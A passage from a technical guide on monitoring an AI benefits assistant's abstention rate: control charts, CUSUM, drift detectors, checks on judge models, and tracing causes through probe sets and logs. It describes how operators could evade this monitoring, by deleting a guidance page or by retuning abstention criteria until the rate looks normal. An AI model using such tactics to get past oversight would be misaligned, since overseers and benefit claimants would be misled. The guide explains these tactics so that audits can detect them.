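A dishonest operator of a benefits assistant could delete the page about an expensive benefit from the guidance, without retraining anything. The assistant would then correctly return NO_EVIDENCE whenever someone asked about that benefit. The scores could be perfectly calibrated, and s and o might not change, because deleting the page turns answerable questions into unanswerable ones. To catch this, an auditor would have to write the probe questions from the benefit rules in the law, not from the agency's guidance.

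## Detecting and explaining a change in the abstention rate

The benefits assistant abstains on about 230 of its 1,000 questions on a normal day. The number varies even when the service has not changed, because the questions differ from day to day. Before investigating a change, the agency has to know how much variation to expect from chance alone.

### Daily limits

If each question has a 23% chance of ending in an abstention, whatever happens to the others, the standard error of the daily rate is

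√(0.23 × 0.77 / 1,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, usually set limits three standard errors above and below the normal value. For the assistant, the limits are 19% and 27%. Such limits produce a false alarm about once every 370 observations, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, or about once a year for a daily check.

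On a Sunday with only 200 questions, the standard error is 3 points and the limits widen to 14% and 32%. Questions also come in clusters, since one news story can prompt 50 people to ask the same thing. If the rate on past days varied more than the formula predicts, the agency should base its limits on that variation.

Checking more often causes more false alarms unless the test corrects for repeated checks. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested the common practice of comparing recent results with a baseline after every new observation and raising an alarm at the 5% significance level. This method raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed. A dashboard that refreshes after every question and turns red at the 5% level would have the same problem.

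Li's alternative treats the evidence as a bet. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each observation by a factor that averages 1 as long as nothing has changed. The chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is then at most one in ten, however often somebody checks it. In the same streams, a version of this test raised a false alarm only 3% of the time.

### Slow changes

Three-sigma limits are slow to reveal a small change. If the abstention rate rises by one standard error, to 24.3%, it will take about 44 days on average for a day to fall outside them. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small deviations in the same direction:

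Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 230 − k).

In this formula, xₜ is the number of abstentions on day t, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the change the operator wants to catch. The agency wants to catch a rise of one standard error, or 13 questions, so it sets k to 7. It sets h to 67, or five standard errors.

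| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 236 | 251 | 240 | 247 | 238 | 255 | 244 | 249 | 241 |
| S | 0 | 14 | 17 | 27 | 28 | 46 | 53 | 65 | 69 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 9, although no single day comes near the upper limit of 270. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects falls. With both running, these settings produce a false alarm about once every 465 days and detect a rise of one standard error in about ten days.

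The baseline of 230 should stay fixed until someone has explained a change. If the software recalculated it from the past 30 days, a slow drift would become part of the baseline and might never trigger an alarm.

### When the rate moves and when it doesn't

Normally 20% of questions are unanswerable, and the assistant abstains on 75% of those and 10% of the answerable ones. This table shows what happens if some of these numbers change but the assistant still gets 5% of its answers to answerable questions wrong.

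| | Abstention rate | Unanswerable questions answered | All wrong answers | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 23% | 50 | 86 | 11% |
| 30% of questions are unanswerable | 29.5% | 75 | about 107 | 15% |
| Abstention on unanswerable questions halves | 15.5% | 125 | 161 | 19% |
| 30% are unanswerable, and abstention on them falls to 53% | 23% | 140 | about 172 | 22% |

After the government announces a new benefit, the share of unanswerable questions might rise to 30%. The abstention rate would then rise to 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 10% = 29.5%, above the upper limit. The assistant hasn't changed, but it would give more wrong answers because it still answers a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

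A model update that halves abstention on unanswerable questions lowers the overall abstention rate to 0.2 × 37.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 15.5%. All 75 extra answers are wrong, though a manager might welcome them.

In the last row, the two effects cancel out, so the rate stays at 23% even though wrong answers to unanswerable questions rise from 50 to 140 a day. A team can cause this by adjusting the criteria for UNKNOWN until the rate looks normal again after a new benefit has pushed it up.

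A chart of the overall rate cannot show that change, but a probe set would. Abstention on the set's unanswerable questions would fall from 75% to 53%, far more than the 5-point margin of error for 300 questions. The agency should therefore run the probe set on a schedule, not only after an alarm.

### Measures that need no graded answers

Unlike probe results and graded samples, confidence scores and output labels are available immediately for every question.

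Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, used falling coverage to formally test for a change in a model's inputs. They run the model on a large sample of ordinary inputs and choose ten confidence thresholds, from one that few inputs pass to one that nearly all pass. For each threshold, they calculate a lower limit that coverage should stay above if the inputs don't change. They then count how many inputs in a recent window pass each threshold, and raise an alarm if coverage falls far enough below the limits.

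The tests covered three image classifiers, with changes ranging from visual noise to unfamiliar objects. With windows of 50 images, the method's AUROC for telling changed windows from unchanged ones was above 0.9 for all three classifiers. In one example with unfamiliar objects, coverage stayed above the limit at the threshold that 90% of ordinary images pass, but the largest shortfall was at a threshold that about 40% pass.

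The benefits agency could therefore learn more by counting how many drafts score above each of several thresholds. On a normal day, 770 of the assistant's drafts score above its threshold of 0.70, and 500 score above 0.97. If 762 scored above 0.70 one day but only 430 above 0.97, the abstention rate would be 23.8%, close to the normal 23%, but the second count would be more than four standard errors below normal. Bar-Shalom and colleagues set only lower limits on coverage, so the agency would also need upper limits to detect an update that makes the assistant answer too often.

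*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on language models that choose from a list of options, much as the benefits agency's model tags questions. Each detector received 200 ordinary items followed by 200 items, some or all of which were different. When all the new items came from an unfamiliar subject, or from a set in which half fitted none of the named options, two of the CUSUM detectors caught 97–100% of the changes, after an average of 2 to 13 items. One tracked how far each input was from familiar ones, and the other tracked the estimated risk of an error.

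The same two detectors caught almost none of the changes in how often each label was the correct one, because each item still looked familiar and the model was as confident as before. A chi-squared test on the model's chosen labels caught 95% of these changes for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 items. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the intended 5%. All the changes were abrupt, so the results don't show how well the detectors would catch a slow drift.

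The benefits agency can run the same test on its reasons for abstaining. Suppose the assistant abstains 230 times as usual, but with a different mix of reasons:

| Reason | Normal day | Today |
|---|---|---|
| OUT_OF_SCOPE | 30 | 25 |
| AMBIGUOUS_QUESTION | 60 | 35 |
| CONFLICTING_EVIDENCE | 15 | 12 |
| NO_EVIDENCE | 105 | 140 |
| LOW_CONFIDENCE | 20 | 18 |

The test divides each squared difference by the normal count and adds up the results, which gives 23.7. Chance alone would produce a value above 18.5 on about one day in a thousand, so the mix has almost certainly changed even though the total hasn't.

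Saeed and colleagues' system responds to an alarm by switching to a stricter threshold, with mixed results. They wanted no more than 10% of its answers to be wrong. On general exam questions, the smaller model missed this target in 44% of streams when the system switched thresholds and 98% when it did not. The larger model missed it in 84% and 100% of streams, respectively. On a set of customer requests, switching made the smaller model miss the target more often (38% of streams, up from 20%), because it gave fewer answers without getting a larger share of them right. An operator can tighten the threshold as a precaution, but still has to find the cause of the alarm.

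Another measure is the average size of a conformal prediction set, the list of options that a model can't rule out. In the AWS demonstration, two ordinary batches of questions had average set sizes of 1.62 and 1.70, with accuracy of 80% and 77%. In a batch with added hard questions, the average rose to 2.28 and accuracy fell to 62%. Set size gives more information than a count of uncertain cases because it distinguishes cases where two options remain from cases where all four do.

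AWS picked the added questions for low confidence, so the average set size was bound to rise. The reported figure implies that the sets for those questions averaged about 3.5 of the four options. If a model made errors with high confidence, the sets would stay small. AWS recommends monitoring the inputs as well and recalibrating after a confirmed change. If nobody has graded any of the new questions, the operator can give more weight to old examples that resemble them.

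In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources, including research papers and the websites of monitoring tools. They concluded that indirect measures are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm. They recommend checking each measure against a sample of the cases it flagged and the cases it didn't. The unflagged cases are essential because only they can reveal the failures the measure missed.

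There is little evidence that monitoring tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine tested theirs in a live service. An agency that buys a monitoring product should therefore test it on a copy of its own system, for example by removing a page from the guidance and seeing whether the product raises an alarm.

### Finding the cause

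The difficulty that Naveed and colleagues' sources mentioned most often was locating the cause of a problem. A change in the abstention rate can come from the questions, the model, the prompt, the search, the guidance or the way the agency counts abstentions.

If a judge model decides which replies are abstentions, the first thing to check is whether its error rate has changed. A judge that mistakes 3% of answers for abstentions already counts about 252 abstentions a day instead of 230. If an update raised that error rate to 8%, the count would rise to about 292 and the measured abstention rate to 29%, almost the same as if 30% of the questions had become unanswerable.

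Li separates the two explanations by having the current judge repeatedly re-score an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items. Because the items and labels never change, a systematic change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

Li tested this with judges that rate the quality of replies. Partway through, a different version of Gemini took over as judge. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five ordinary items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

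A judge with a stricter prompt is harder to diagnose, because its lower scores look like a decline in the system. On the first dataset, Li's method identified the judge as a cause in 110 of 120 runs when it waited for up to 300 more items before attributing the lower scores to the system. In half of those runs, the system had also got worse. The method reports only the judge in such cases, so the team has to check the system again after repairing the judge.

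Once the count is reliable, the agency should rerun the probe set. If the abstention rates on the set's answerable and unanswerable questions are the same as before, the mix of incoming questions has probably changed. If either rate is different, something in the system has changed.

Comparing the results question by question makes this check more sensitive. Suppose that, out of 300 unanswerable questions, the assistant now answers 20 on which it used to abstain and abstains on 5 that it used to answer. Its abstention rate on these questions has fallen by only 5 points, which could be chance if the two runs had used different questions. But if each of the 25 changes were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about once in 250 tries.

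The agency should next compare versions of the model and the prompt, changing one at a time, because a new model with an old prompt may behave differently from both the old pair and the new pair. It can do this only if it logs which model and prompt versions produced each reply and can still run the old ones.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure for such comparisons:

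D = the share of requests on which the two versions choose a different outcome.

Comparing whether two versions of an assistant answer, abstain or escalate on each question can reveal changes that don't affect the overall abstention rate. For example, both versions might abstain on 230 of the same 1,000 questions, but the new one might answer 60 that the old one declined and decline 60 that the old one answered. The abstention rate is unchanged, but the outcome differs on 12% of the questions. Some of this difference may be random, so the operator should also run the old version twice on the same questions and measure how often its outcomes differ between runs.

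As Abbas and colleagues point out, a change in outcome may be an improvement, so someone has to read the affected cases. D also misses changes in the content of an answer. If the old version gave the heating payment as £320 and the new one gives last winter's £300, both count as answers.

If neither the model nor the prompt explains the change, the agency should inspect retrieval. A page may have moved, or an update to the search index may have left out part of the guidance. The agency can test this by giving the current model the passages the search returned for the same questions before the change. If the abstention rate returns to its earlier level, the fault lies in the search or the guidance. The log therefore needs to include the text of the passages, or at least a reference to a stored version.

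Finally, the agency can group the new abstentions by topic and reason, and compare them with those from a normal week. Together with the probe results, they often point to a cause:

| Probe set | New abstentions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No change | One topic, mostly NO_EVIDENCE | Users are asking about something the guidance doesn't cover. |
| More abstention on answerable questions about one topic | The same topic, mostly NO_EVIDENCE | The search no longer finds a page. |
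| More abstention on many topics | Many topics and reasons | A new model or prompt is more cautious. |
| No change | Many topics, mostly AMBIGUOUS_QUESTION | Users are giving less detail, perhaps because the question form has changed. |

The first two causes look the same if the probe set has no questions on the topic, so someone should also search the guidance by hand. This method can't explain a fall in the rate, because there are no new abstentions to group. In that case, the agency has to look at questions the old version would have declined, which it can find by running that version on the questions the assistant now answers.

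### Unanswered questions as gaps in the guidance

Some chatbot platforms already help operators find missing content in this way. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*, a guide to its chatbot builder Copilot Studio, recommends looking at when a chatbot has trouble answering and how it uses its sources. According to Microsoft, an operator can select the percentage of unanswered questions to see those questions, but needs permission to view transcripts. The software can also group the past week's questions into up to ten themes and show the number of questions, the answer rate and users' reactions for each.

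Not every product has a list of the questions it failed to answer. In *Copilot Reporting* (2026), a discussion on the community forum of the customer-service company Intercom, a user asked to see the questions that Intercom's Copilot couldn't answer for support staff. Nico Magbiray replied that the reports covered usage more than gaps and had no dedicated list of failures.

A list of unanswered questions should show the reason for each abstention, because the people who maintain the guidance can fix only some of them. Of the benefits assistant's 230 daily abstentions, they can fix 80, of which 65 concern something missing from the guidance and 15 involve conflicting passages.

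The list also omits the 50 unanswerable questions that the assistant answers anyway. Finding these requires grading a sample of answers. Some of them also reveal gaps in the guidance, and these gaps are more urgent because users have already received wrong answers.
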